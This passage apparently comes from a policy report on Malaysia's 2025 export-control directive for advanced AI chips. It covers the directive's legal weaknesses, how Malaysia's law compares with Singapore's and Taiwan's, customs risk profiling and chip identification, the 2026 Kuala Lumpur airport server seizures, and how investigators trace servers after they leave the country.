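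### The 2025 directive on AI chips

On 14 July 2025, under the US pressure described above, Malaysia applied section 12 to AI chips. Vimala Murugan, who heads the permit system as Strategic Trade Controller, signed MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which took effect the same day. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the chip requirements to July 2026, a year too late, possibly because Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the measure that month.

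#### Which chips the directive covers

Annex I of the directive sets out the chips by performance, using the US formula for TPP. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that its main entry, 3U090, mirrors the US entry 3A090. The "U" stands for an unlisted item. The entry covers data-centre chips that meet either of the US tests described earlier (a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92). It also covers weaker chips in two bands:

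- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

A chip made for some other use, such as gaming, is covered only if its TPP reaches 4,800. Entry 4U090 covers computers that contain any chip within 3U090, so it easily covers the twenty H100 servers in the earlier example.

Malaysia's thresholds do not cover Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, so it narrowly misses each test. The US government had noticed the same gap in its own thresholds and told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to send H20s to China. Malaysia adopted the thresholds three months later without adding anything to cover the H20.

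MITI announced the directive in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), but the directive covers any sufficiently powerful chip, including those from Chinese or European designers. This makes it easier to defend in Beijing than the announcement suggests.

#### What the exporter has to submit

The exporter emails a completed assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The form lists the chip model, quantity, country of origin, end user, intended use, final destination and, if available, the carrier and tracking number. The secretariat then decides whether the exporter needs a permit.

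A permit application must include the manufacturer's export classification of the product and a re-export licence from the country of origin. For an Nvidia chip, that means a licence from BIS. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* requires the US licence only "if applicable", which is sensible because US law does not require one for every destination.

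Asking for the BIS licence lets Malaysia follow US policy without copying it into Malaysian law. Under section 15 of the Act, an application lapses if the exporter doesn't supply a document that MITI has requested. An exporter with no BIS licence for China therefore can't complete the application, and MITI doesn't have to refuse the sale. If BIS starts granting such licences, Malaysia can issue permits without changing its rules. This lets Malaysia keep up with changes in US policy, but it also means that a US agency largely decides who can get a Malaysian permit. That is hard to reconcile with the government's position that it is simply enforcing its own law.

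The guideline also lists warning signs for companies to check before they apply, such as a newly established buyer placing a large order, or goods bound for a free zone with no clear onward destination. A forwarder that ignores these signs will find it harder to claim ignorance later. In its invitation to an October 2025 workshop run with the US State Department, MITI told forwarders that the directive makes them legally liable for compliance (MITI's *Announcements* (2025)).

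#### Whether the chips are on the main list

When MITI announced the directive, it was still considering whether to add US-origin AI chips to the Strategic Items List, and a year later it had not done so. The ministry's page *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. In its notice to the WTO, Malaysia still described the chips as "unlisted strategic goods" (WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026)). Ministers' public statements in November 2026 do not suggest that this had changed.

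### Why the weapons test is a problem

MITI has described the duty on exporters in three different ways. Its announcement required a permit for every export, transit and transshipment of a powerful US-origin chip. MITI asks for the assessment form in its guideline whenever a chip meets, or might meet, the Annex I thresholds. The directive requires notice only if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The Act defines such an activity as supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do so.

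A court would start from the Act and the directive, because a press statement can't create a criminal offence. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons use does not, on a plain reading, have to give notice. Baker McKenzie likewise doubts how far MITI can use the directive against sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

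Suppose the forwarder sends the twenty servers to an online retailer in Shenzhen, which wants them to recommend products to shoppers. If the shipment needed a BIS licence and nobody had one, the forwarder has broken US law. But nobody involved had reason to suspect the servers would be used for weapons, so the forwarder apparently did not have to notify MITI. In that case there is no offence under section 12, and customs would have to justify the seizure on some other ground, such as the false description of the goods.

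The weapons test probably came from an earlier directive on ball bearings. MITI issued that directive in December 2024 for certain ball bearings that might go into weapons, and it set the same two conditions in almost the same words. Those conditions make sense for ball bearings, since nearly all exports of them are harmless and the government wants to hear only about the suspicious ones, but with AI chips the aim was to see every shipment.

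#### How a prosecutor could answer

A prosecutor might point out that the Act is wider than the directive. The directive applies if a weapons use is "intended or likely", whereas section 12 applies if the exporter has reason to believe that the goods "may" be used that way. The definition of restricted activity also includes dealing with people engaged in weapons work, even if the sale itself has nothing to do with weapons. If the forwarder knew that the buyer in Shenzhen also supplied a missile institute, a court could convict whatever the retailer planned to do with the servers. These arguments help when investigators have good evidence about the buyer, but smugglers usually sell through front companies to hide who the buyer is. Relabelling the crates shows that the forwarder had something to hide, but it doesn't show a link to a weapons programme.

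The best answer relies on a third trigger in section 12 that the directive doesn't use. An exporter must also give notice after the authorities have informed them that an item will or may be used for a restricted activity. The prosecutor then has to prove only that the ministry had informed the exporter, not what the exporter knew or suspected about weapons.

MITI used this route four weeks after the chip directive. In MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), the Controller "informs" traders that isocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals, may be used in a restricted activity. Anyone exporting them then needs a permit, whatever the exporter knew. Isocyanates go mostly into products such as foam and paint, so MITI evidently thinks it can use this wording for goods with overwhelmingly civilian uses.

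The prosecutor could argue that MITI had already done the same for chips. The opening paragraph of the chip directive refers to "Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chips that may be used in a restricted activity", so anyone who read it had arguably been informed. The defence would reply that the directive goes on to require notice only from exporters who know or suspect a weapons use, and that a reader would naturally assume this was the whole duty. Courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal provision in favour of the accused, so the defence would probably win this argument.

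MITI could settle the question by reissuing the chip directive in the words it used for isocyanates. An exporter might object that informing everybody about every powerful chip makes the weapons test meaningless. The objection has some force, but section 12 requires only that the item "may" be used for a restricted activity, and BIS has argued since 2022 that AI chips can help a state design weapons. BIS used the same method in August 2022, when it first restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China by informing the company in a letter that it now needed a licence.

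#### Servers that may already be on the list

Some AI servers may need a permit under section 9, whatever their use. Annex I includes products that contain a powerful AI chip and already fall under entries on the Strategic Items List, such as 4A003 for fast computers and 5A002 for encryption equipment. It gives these products codes such as 4A003.u and treats them as unlisted. But the Act defines unlisted items as items not on the list, so the directive can't exempt a listed computer from section 9. Baker McKenzie therefore advises exporters to check their chips against both the list and Annex I.

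A prosecutor with a seized server should therefore first check whether it meets one of the older entries. If it does, the missing permit is an offence on its own and the weapons question no longer matters. The answer will vary by model, because the older entries measure different things. For example, 4A003 measures a computer's speed at high-precision arithmetic, which AI chips are not mainly built for. The prosecutor would need an expert to explain the classification to the court.

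#### A gap after notice

Section 12 has another drafting problem. Subsection (1) requires an exporter to notify the ministry, which can then refuse the shipment or require a permit. But the penalty clause applies only to a person who "contravenes subsection (1)", and an exporter who gives notice, is refused and ships anyway has arguably complied with that subsection. The prosecution would answer that the penalties refer to shipping "without a permit", which would make little sense if exporters could ignore a refusal. A court might well accept that. Few smugglers will give the ministry 30 days' notice, so the gap matters less than the weapons test, but parliament could close it with one sentence.

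#### What officials said in November 2026

The uncertainty remained sixteen months after the directive. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, and that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against this practice. The next day MITI said that its check on re-exports would also look at whether they had been "in accordance with the law", according to The Straits Times's *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The following week a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other enforcement agencies would help with the review, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

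The Digital Ministry's review suggests that not every unpermitted export of an AI chip is clearly an offence. But the ministry doesn't administer the Strategic Trade Act and may just have been cautious.

### Directive, ministerial order or act of parliament

A directive is the quickest way to make a rule, but also the easiest to challenge. The Controller needed no vote or Gazette order and could impose the chip rule the day the directive was signed, a week after President Trump's tariff letter. But the Controller can issue directives only within the powers parliament has granted, and the chip directive relies on general powers to deal with unlisted items and to guide export screening. If MITI tried to punish an exporter who had no duty under section 12, the exporter could argue that the Controller had in effect created a new offence.

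An act of parliament avoids that argument, because courts seldom question parliament's power to create an offence. But passing one takes much longer. MITI consulted on changes to the Strategic Trade Act in January 2025, hoping to have them in force a year later, but parliament does not appear to have passed them yet.

Malaysia has a middle option, which is for the minister to add AI chips to the Strategic Items List by an order under section 7. Section 9 would then require a permit for every export, transit and transshipment, without any test of whether the chips were linked to weapons. Parliament would not have to vote, and a legal challenge would be difficult because section 7 allows the minister to list "any items". The change could also be quick. MITI announced the last revision of the list on 2 May 2025 and brought it into force a month later.

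Listing would add work for honest exporters, who would need a permit even to return a faulty server to its manufacturer. That burden looks manageable, because MITI aims to decide on complete applications within five working days and offers permits for repeated shipments to companies with an approved compliance programme. The political objections may matter more. The list has followed controls that many countries share, and adding an item because the United States controls it would break with that practice. A directive is also easier to withdraw quietly than a listing if US policy changes. These reasons might have justified waiting a few months to see what Washington would do, but they don't explain a delay of more than a year very well, given the doubts that law firms raised within weeks of the directive.

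Some problems do need parliament. A minister's order can't create a permit for imports, raise the maximum fines or make brokers register when they have no reason to suspect a weapons use. The changes in the 2025 consultation would help with other parts of the work. As Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2025) describes them, they would:

- let MITI change the Strategic Items List by a simple notification instead of a Gazette order
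- give enforcement powers to port, marine and aviation officials
- strengthen officers' powers to examine documents and digital data when they check whether an item is controlled
- let technical officers testify as experts on the basis of documents, without testing the goods
- make documents and digital records that officers have obtained admissible in court

The last two would make a chip case much easier to prosecute, since most of the evidence in such a case is datasheets, emails and shipping records. MITI officials said in slides on the review that they wanted to address "absence of regulatory coverage, ambiguity and uncertainty". Yet none of the main proposals would remove the weapons test from section 12, probably because MITI drafted them six months before it applied that section to AI chips.

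### How other countries' laws compare

Singapore and Taiwan each have strategic trade controls that combine a list of controlled goods with a catch-all rule for unlisted goods that might go into weapons.

| Country and law | Are AI chips listed as such? | Is transit covered? | Is there a catch-all? | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: Strategic Trade Act 2010 | No; a directive covers them under the catch-all | Yes | Yes, tied to weapons of mass destruction | 10 years and RM10 million |
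| Singapore: Strategic Goods (Control) Act | No | Yes, with exemptions for some goods | Yes, tied to weapons of mass destruction | First offence: 2 years and S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater |
| Taiwan: Foreign Trade Act | Planned as of October 2026 | Yes, for restricted destinations | Yes, tied to weapons | 5 years and NT$1.5 million |

Prosecutors would face the same difficulty with Singapore's catch-all control as with Malaysia's if they applied it to commercial chips. Singapore has not tried this and relies on false-declaration cases instead.

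Singapore's fines suit expensive goods better than Malaysia's do. If the twenty servers were worth US$6 million, a Singapore court could impose a fine of US$18 million for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. A Malaysian court could fine a company no more than about US$5 million, whatever the shipment was worth. However, Malaysia allows much longer prison terms, which an individual smuggler may fear more than a fine.

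Taiwan is preparing the kind of legal change that Malaysia has put off. In October 2026 its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports. This would make it a crime under the Foreign Trade Act to send restricted AI hardware to China. When he made the announcement, prosecutors could charge suspected smugglers only under other local laws, such as those on fraud and forgery. Kung linked the change to commitments in Taiwan's own trade agreement with the United States but gave no date for it.

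A Taiwanese listing could matter more than a Malaysian one because so many AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan. Exporters of goods on Taiwan's strategic list need a permit, so officials could ask about the end user before a server leaves the factory. Asking would leave prosecutors a signed statement to use if the server later turned up in China, though it wouldn't expose a convincing front company in Malaysia. The maximum fine is about US$50,000, less than the price of a single eight-chip server, so any deterrent would have to come from the prison term.

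Smugglers could also use Thailand or the United Arab Emirates. Thailand's 2019 act on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction covers export, transit, transshipment and brokering. It also has a catch-all, so Thai officials would face the same question about commercial chips as Malaysian officials. In 2021, the United Arab Emirates replaced an older statute with a federal decree-law on goods subject to non-proliferation controls. The decree-law applies in the country's free zones, which handle much of its re-export trade.

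Indonesia has had no single strategic trade law, so its officials have worked from separate laws on customs, trade, nuclear energy and chemical weapons. Customs can pursue false declarations, and export smuggling carries up to ten years in prison, but an Indonesian officer would have little reason to hold an honestly declared AI server bound for China. If Malaysia adds the chips to its control list, smugglers will have a reason to move their business to a country where they can declare the chips honestly.

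## Selecting, inspecting and seizing shipments

In 2026, customs officers seized 102 AI servers in two inspections at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork for both shipments described the servers as components. Officers at a busy airport can open only a small fraction of the crates, so they start with cargo records to find shipments like these. When they open a crate, they have to identify the chip inside and have a legal reason to keep the shipment.

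The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement also requires customs services, as far as possible, to choose which imports, exports and transit cargo to check based on risk, according to *Getting Down to Business*, a guide from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

### What officers know before a shipment arrives

The main record of an air shipment is the air waybill. It lists the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the route, the number of pieces, their weight and a short description. The airline records all the waybills on a flight in a manifest. The customs declaration adds a value and a tariff code, and officers can ask for invoices, packing lists, licences and insurance certificates.

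Officers check a shipment's papers in three steps, according to the *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports* (Osborne, 2023), which King's College London produced with US State Department funding. The officer gets a detailed description of the goods, finds out whether the law controls them, and checks that any required licence exists. With AI servers, the officer may be unable to complete the first step, because chip models and speeds appear in datasheets, which don't usually accompany the customs papers.

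Transit countries also often receive very little shipping data, or receive it at very short notice, according to *Where there's a will, there's a way* by McColm, Vas and colleagues at the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services. A flight from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur takes about five hours, so even a manifest sent at take-off leaves officers little time.

The consignee's name may not help much either. Forwarders often combine several customers' cargo under one master waybill that names an agent as the consignee, and the customer's name appears only on a separate "house" waybill. An officer who checks the consignee against a watch list is then checking only the agent, which may handle thousands of legal shipments. Smugglers can use this, and in 2024 a group bringing edible bird's nests through Kuala Lumpur airport named a shipping agent as the consignee,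 customs officials said in Malay Mail's *Customs seize 196kg of smuggled bird's nests valued at RM1.57m at KLIA* (2024).

### Why tariff codes do not pick out AI servers

Every declaration includes a code from the Harmonized System, the product classification that customs services around the world use to charge duty. Computers fall under heading 8471 and their parts under heading 8473. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Laptops have their own subheading within 8471, so an officer with the full code can rule them out. But 8471.50 also covers ordinary servers, and 8473.30 also covers ordinary graphics cards.

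Tariff codes classify a machine by its type, while the chip controls depend on how fast it calculates, so a server with eight H100s can travel under the same code as an email server with no AI chip. Most controlled goods have this mismatch. Christopher Nelson, a former BIS analyst, explains in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that one controlled product can travel under several tariff codes, and that one code can cover several controlled products along with many uncontrolled ones.

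Traders also choose the code themselves, with little oversight. Malaysian officials have not published the codes used for the servers they seized. But an exporter who describes servers as "electronic components" would probably pick a code for electronic parts in chapter 85 of the tariff. An officer who searched only headings 8471 and 8473 would miss the shipment.

Governments could create a separate code for servers with controlled chips. McColm and colleagues report that the 2022 edition of the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System gave separate codes to some dual-use goods that had shared codes with everyday products. A smuggler could still declare the wrong code, but honestly declared AI servers would no longer be grouped with other goods. Declaring the wrong code would also be a specific false statement, which would help prosecutors in countries like Singapore that rely on false-declaration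 charges.

### Building a risk profile

Officers use risk profiles, which combine several warning signs, to decide which shipments to open. The WCO publishes a voluntary guide for customs services on enforcing strategic trade controls. It has one part for senior managers and another for the officers who check cargo, with descriptions of many controlled goods arranged by tariff chapter. The December 2023 edition added annexes on auditing traders and investigating suspected breaches, according to WCO News' *The updated 2023 version of the STCE Implementation Guide is available* (2024).

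The guide also describes how a customs service should organise this work. In the passages Nelson quotes, a service with an "established" capability has teams that can inspect outbound cargo, a national targeting centre and the ability to act on tips. At a more advanced stage, customs and licensing officials regularly share what they learn. For AI chips, this would be especially useful in Malaysia, because MITI receives the exporters' assessment forms and customs sees the crates. Together they could look for shipments that resemble AI servers but have no form.

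The WCO keeps its detailed risk indicators for air cargo in a separate, members-only volume. Osborne advises customs services to keep their methods secret even from partner countries, so that criminals can't learn which shipments attract attention. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how good Malaysia's profiles are.

Osborne's general warning signs include a first-time exporter, a trading company as the buyer, an agent who presses for quick release, and a purchase far beyond the buyer's means, such as US$15 million of goods for a company with a budget of US$100,000. Many honest traders show one of these signs, because all trading companies start out new and forwarders press for quick release when their customers are waiting. A useful profile therefore needs to combine several signs. Osborne thinks a licensing body or central customs office should build it, since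 a single port handles too few cases.

#### Weight and value as a fingerprint

Customs agencies can also learn what a controlled product looks like in cargo data. *Strategic Trade Control Enforcement* (Sudarsono, 2021), a set of training slides from Indonesian customs, does this for capacitors, which store electric charge. The slides compare the size, mass, value and quantity of common capacitors with those of the few types that have weapons uses, and call the result a "fingerprint".

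AI servers also have a distinctive weight and value per kilogram. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, or 170 in its packaging. At US$300,000, it is worth roughly US$2,300 a kilogram without the packaging. An ordinary server might weigh 25 kilograms and cost US$8,000, or US$320 a kilogram.

Customs officers can detect a false declaration by comparing a shipment's declared value with its weight, which the airline measures. Suppose the forwarder in the earlier example declares the twenty relabelled servers as US$60,000 of office equipment. The crates weigh 3,400 kilograms, so at US$3 a kilogram, flying them to Shenzhen would cost about US$10,000, a sixth of their declared value. An officer might wonder why anyone would fly cheap office equipment to a city full of factories. If the forwarder instead declares the true value of US$6 million, it would be implausibly high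 for 3,400 kilograms of office equipment.

Smugglers could more plausibly declare AI servers as "computer components". Companies often send valuable components by air, so neither the price nor the use of air freight would look odd. Inspectors might still notice the weight of each piece, because components usually travel in small cartons, while an AI server needs a crate that takes several people or a forklift to move.

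Nelson (2021), in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning*, proposes training a computer model to find such fingerprints. Officials would:

1. collect past declarations for one type of controlled product and see which tariff codes exporters used
2. add declarations for uncontrolled goods under the same codes
3. train the model to tell the two groups apart by features such as weight, value, quantity and destination
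4. test it on declarations left out of the training, then use it to score new shipments

Controlled goods are rare, so a model that labelled every shipment uncontrolled would be right most of the time. Nelson therefore adds artificial examples that blend the features of real controlled shipments. Officers would then look for shipments with a high score and no licence.

Malaysia would have trouble training such a model for AI chips. Its permit rule dates only from July 2025, so there are few past declarations to train on. Most of those would come from honest exporters, leaving few examples of the dishonest ones officers want to find. The model would have to rely on features that are hard to fake, such as weight.

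### How many inspections it takes to find a smuggled shipment

Even a good risk profile leads to many fruitless inspections. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 server consignments pass through an airport in a year and 20 of them are illicit. A profile that flags 80% of the illicit consignments and 2% of the rest would flag 16 illicit consignments and about 200 legitimate ones.

Illicit consignments flagged: 20 × 0.80 = 16

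Lawful consignments flagged: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Officers who use the profile open about 216 consignments and find 16 of the 20 illicit ones, so roughly one inspection in 13 succeeds. If they had picked 216 consignments at random, they would probably have found one or none. The profile makes each inspection about 37 times as likely to find an illicit consignment.

The cause is the number of lawful consignments. They outnumber the illicit ones by 499 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than a high detection rate among the smugglers. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

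| Change to the example | Illicit consignments found | Lawful consignments opened | Inspections per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 200 | 13.5 |
| The profile flags 95% of illicit consignments | 19 | 200 | 11.5 |
| The profile flags 0.5% of lawful consignments | 16 | 50 | 4.1 |
| Only 2 of the 10,000 consignments are illicit | 1.6 | 200 | 126 |

Information that clears lawful shipments saves officers the most work. Customs could get it from permit records, a list of trusted traders, or the monthly reports that suppliers now send BIS, if BIS shared them. It could also ask the forwarder for a datasheet and the house waybill before opening anything. If these documents cleared three-quarters of the 200 lawful consignments, officers would have to open only 66, of which about one in four would be illicit. But the request would warn a smuggler, so officers should first make sure the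 goods can't leave.

A better detection rate barely reduces the number of inspections per find, but it stops three more shipments. If each contained twenty servers, together they would hold US$18 million of hardware, which might justify accepting more false alarms.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for a customs manager, because nobody knows how many consignments are illicit. If 50 inspections find nothing, the profile may be poor or few consignments may be illicit. A tip about a particular consignment avoids much of this problem. If an informant is right half the time, officers will average one find for every two inspections.

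The 2% error rate is realistic for some kinds of screening. IHS Markit (2021), a company that sold trade-screening software, tested its product on 100,000 descriptions from real bills of lading. The software flagged 3,408 of them as military or dual-use goods, but 2,266 of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the goods that were neither. One flag in three was correct, a much higher share than in the example above. But the software screened for controlled goods, which are much more common than smuggled ones, and most of them probably had any licence they needed. It also relied on descriptions, so it would have had little chance of flagging a server labelled "electronic components".

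### Identifying the chip

An X-ray scan can show that a crate of "office equipment" contains servers, but it is less likely to show whether they need a permit, so officers usually have to open the crate. Osborne warns that scans rarely have enough detail for strategic goods and can't, for example, distinguish a controlled pump from an uncontrolled one.

Officers can start with the label on the server's case, which gives the maker, model and serial number. Sudarsono likewise tells officers to use the nameplate to identify an industrial pump. A server's model number may not show which chips it contains, because manufacturers sell many models with a choice of chips. A technician may have to remove the lid and read the part numbers on the boards, or switch the server on and use its software to identify the chips. Switching it on can change logs that investigators will want later, so it is safer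 for officers to photograph the labels and let a forensic specialist switch it on.

Once the officer has identified the chip, its datasheet gives the figures for the TPP calculation described earlier. Few customs officers know AI hardware well enough to do this confidently. The usual solution is reachback, the customs term for sending photographs and part numbers to an expert elsewhere and holding the goods until the expert gives an opinion. This works only if the expert replies quickly. McColm and colleagues report that many of the 114 countries involved in a 2018 WCO operation said afterwards that they lacked fast, reliable reachback, and that a 2020 exercise with ten Southeast Asian countries revealed the same problem.

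In Malaysia, MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat is the obvious body to certify a chip, since it already assesses the chips that exporters report. Malaysian officials have not said who identified the chips in the seized servers. An informal opinion is enough to justify holding a crate for inspection, but a court will need a witness who can explain the classification. MITI's proposal to let technical officers testify from documents would make it easier to provide one.

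These checks depend on honest inspectors. In January 2025, Malaysia's anti-corruption commission arrested 14 people, including six customs officers, over the smuggling of vapes through Kuala Lumpur airport's cargo centre. Investigators suspected that officers had taken thousands of ringgit per container to let cargo skip the scanners, according to Malay Mail's *MACC nabs 14, including customs officers, in RM8m vape smuggling bust* (2025). If the allegation is right, even the best risk profile would have made no difference to those containers. Osborne recommends having more than one person on duty for clearance work. It would also help if a central office chose the shipments and checked that inspectors opened them.

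### Holding the goods

Officers may detain goods briefly to identify them, or seize them as evidence of a suspected offence. Osborne gives no time limit for either because the limits depend on national law. Malaysian customs had already held the servers for three weeks when it announced the June seizure, and it has not said how long it may keep them.

AI hardware loses value quickly as newer chips come out, so long detentions are expensive. If the servers seized in October lost 30% of their value in a year, they would lose about US$10,000 in value each day they were held. An honest owner would want compensation for that loss. Osborne recommends that national law protect inspectors from liability for delays and damage. Without that protection, an officer who is unsure about a US$12 million shipment has a strong reason to release it.

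The seizures also show that officers don't always follow MITI's general advice, described earlier, that customs will let a shipment leave while officials assess it. An officer who finds a false description has good reason to hold the goods, because the exporter has already misled customs.

### Inspecting a free trade zone

Both seizures took place in the airport's free trade zone. Customs was already seizing goods from warehouses there before the chip rule. Officers found the smuggled bird's nests in one of them in July 2024. Earlier that month, they had found 322,000 cigarettes declared as clothing in another airport warehouse. They opened both investigations under the ordinary Customs Act. So Malaysian customs can seize goods from warehouses in the zone in practice as well as in law.

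The bird's nests were easier to police than AI servers because importing them into Malaysia required a permit. The group had falsely declared them as transshipment cargo, according to the Malay Mail, presumably to avoid that requirement. AI chips need no import permit but fall under the Strategic Trade Act when in transit, so a chip smuggler has the opposite incentive, to falsely declare that the goods are staying in Malaysia.

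The people behind the June shipment apparently didn't do this. The airport's customs director told reporters that the shipment's papers listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Officers therefore had written evidence that the servers were due to leave the country, and could act while the crates were still in the warehouse.

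A more careful smuggler would declare the servers accurately on import and name a Malaysian data centre as the buyer. Officers who opened the crates on arrival would find what the papers described. The offence would come later, when somebody relabelled the servers and booked them on a flight to China, and customs would have only the time between booking and departure to notice. To catch this kind of smuggling, officers need to compare outgoing cargo with earlier imports. If both records are kept in one system and somebody checks them, it should be easy to match twenty 170-kilogram crates that arrive as servers and leave a month later as office equipment.

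### The Kuala Lumpur airport seizures

On the afternoon of 5 June 2026, a customs enforcement team inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the zone. The main accounts are Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) for June and The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* for October. The Straits Times figure is in Singapore dollars. The US dollar values below come from CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid* and the Associated Press (2026).

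| | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value in ringgit | RM52.9 million | RM49.5 million |
| Value in US dollars | Nearly US$13 million | About US$12.2 million |
| Value per server | About US$180,000 | About US$407,000 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Date of announcement | 26 June | 28 October |

Each October server was valued at more than twice as much. Exchange rates can't explain this, since a dollar bought about the same number of ringgit in both months. The October servers may have had newer chips or more of them, or customs may have valued the shipments differently, for instance by using an invoice for one and a market price for the other. Officials haven't published the chip model or the number of chips per server, so the price difference is weak evidence of what was inside.

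Officials said the exporters had falsely declared the servers and sent them through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the way to the final destination. They described no physical concealment, such as hidden compartments or disguised machines. At the June press conference, they also described a case in which smugglers had hidden 4,760 vape cartridges, suspected of containing methamphetamine, inside computer casings and declared them as computer spare parts. Inspecting suspicious shipments of computer parts may therefore uncover drugs as well as chips, which would make the failed searches for AI servers less wasteful than the arithmetic suggests.

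Customs opened the June investigation under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all control whose weapons test is disputed. Officials called the servers suspected "unlisted items", so they were apparently not relying on the simpler permit requirement for listed goods. Investigators may therefore still have to find a link to weapons.

#### One network, five cases

In October, customs officials said they suspected that the network behind the June shipment was also behind the new one. They linked the network to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The October case was the fifth of the year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

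The June and October seizures alone add up to RM102.4 million. The other three cases may have been small, or officers may have stopped those shipments without seizing much. The "more than RM100 million" total may also have been a loose minimum, with the true amount much higher. Officials declined to give details, so it would be a mistake to count all five cases as large seizures.

If the officials are right about the network, it kept using the same airport zone and much the same cover story after losing nearly US$13 million of servers in June. The network might have been careless, or the October shipment might already have been on its way through the supply chain. Most shipments might also have been getting through. A network that could sell servers in China for 50% more than it paid would break even with a third of them seized, before other costs.

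The public doesn't know what led officers to either warehouse. Officers may have used a risk profile, an informant's tip or information from another government. By October, they could also have used records from the June case to look for related companies. The seizures are therefore poor evidence for any particular method of selecting cargo, but they do show that Malaysian officers can recognise falsely described AI servers and are willing to seize them.

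If every seized server had eight chips, the two shipments contained 816, less than 0.2% of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The two shipments were still worth nearly twice as much as the 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records.

Officials have said only that the October servers came from one Asian country and were going to another. They have not named the countries, the chip's maker or the intended recipient. China is the most likely destination, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* notes, but customs has not confirmed this. For help with the investigation, officers called in the Malaysian companies that had handled the shipments. No arrests had been reported by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*, and officials have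 not disclosed whether prosecutors have charged anyone since.

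## Tracing servers after they leave the country

Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport were able to seize 102 servers because the crates were still in a warehouse. Police often hear about a shipment only after it has left, and then have to work out from records where the servers went and who lied. Singapore began investigating several companies in this way in February 2025, and has since charged five people and six companies. The charges are allegations unless proved in court. The same investigation covers Megaspeed, the cloud company behind one of the two largest alleged smuggling cases, but Singapore has not charged it.

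### What investigators need and who holds it

Suppose a Singapore company orders the twenty servers from the earlier example and signs a form falsely telling the supplier that it will use them itself. It sends them by lorry to Johor, Malaysia, and a forwarder there flies them to Shenzhen, where somebody else uses them. Singapore police can arrest whoever signed the form, but they can't search a warehouse in Johor or count the machines in Shenzhen. K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said of a similar route that "we have no visibility beyond our borders", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

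| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and invoices | Who bought which servers, when and at what price | The buyer and the supplier |
| End-user statement | What the buyer told the supplier about who would use the servers | The buyer and the supplier |
| Customs declarations, waybills and delivery receipts | The route and the declared destination | Customs in each country, carriers and forwarders |
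| Bank records | Who really paid and who profited | Banks in each country the money passed through |
| Serial numbers | Whether a server in one place is the same one that a supplier sold in another | The manufacturer and whoever has the server |
| Data-centre records | Whether anyone installed the servers at the declared address | The data centre's operator |

Serial numbers link the other records together. The manufacturer knows which numbers it shipped on each order, so if inspectors in Johor find only twelve of the twenty servers, they can tell which eight are missing. They still don't know where those eight went unless somebody reads the serial numbers wherever the servers ended up. In the US case over Supermicro servers, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up fake equipment to pass inventory audits, so inspectors need to check the boards inside a server as well as the label on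 its case.

Even complete records of the route may not prove that the exporter lied, because it may have expected the servers to stay in Malaysia. Dates can show whether it did. If the company agreed on 1 March to sell the servers to somebody else and signed the end-user form on 10 March, it knew the form was false when it signed. Police may find the sales contract, or emails about it, on a laptop in Singapore. If the only sign of a lie is that the servers later turned up in China, police need records from at least two other countries.

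### The Singapore server fraud case

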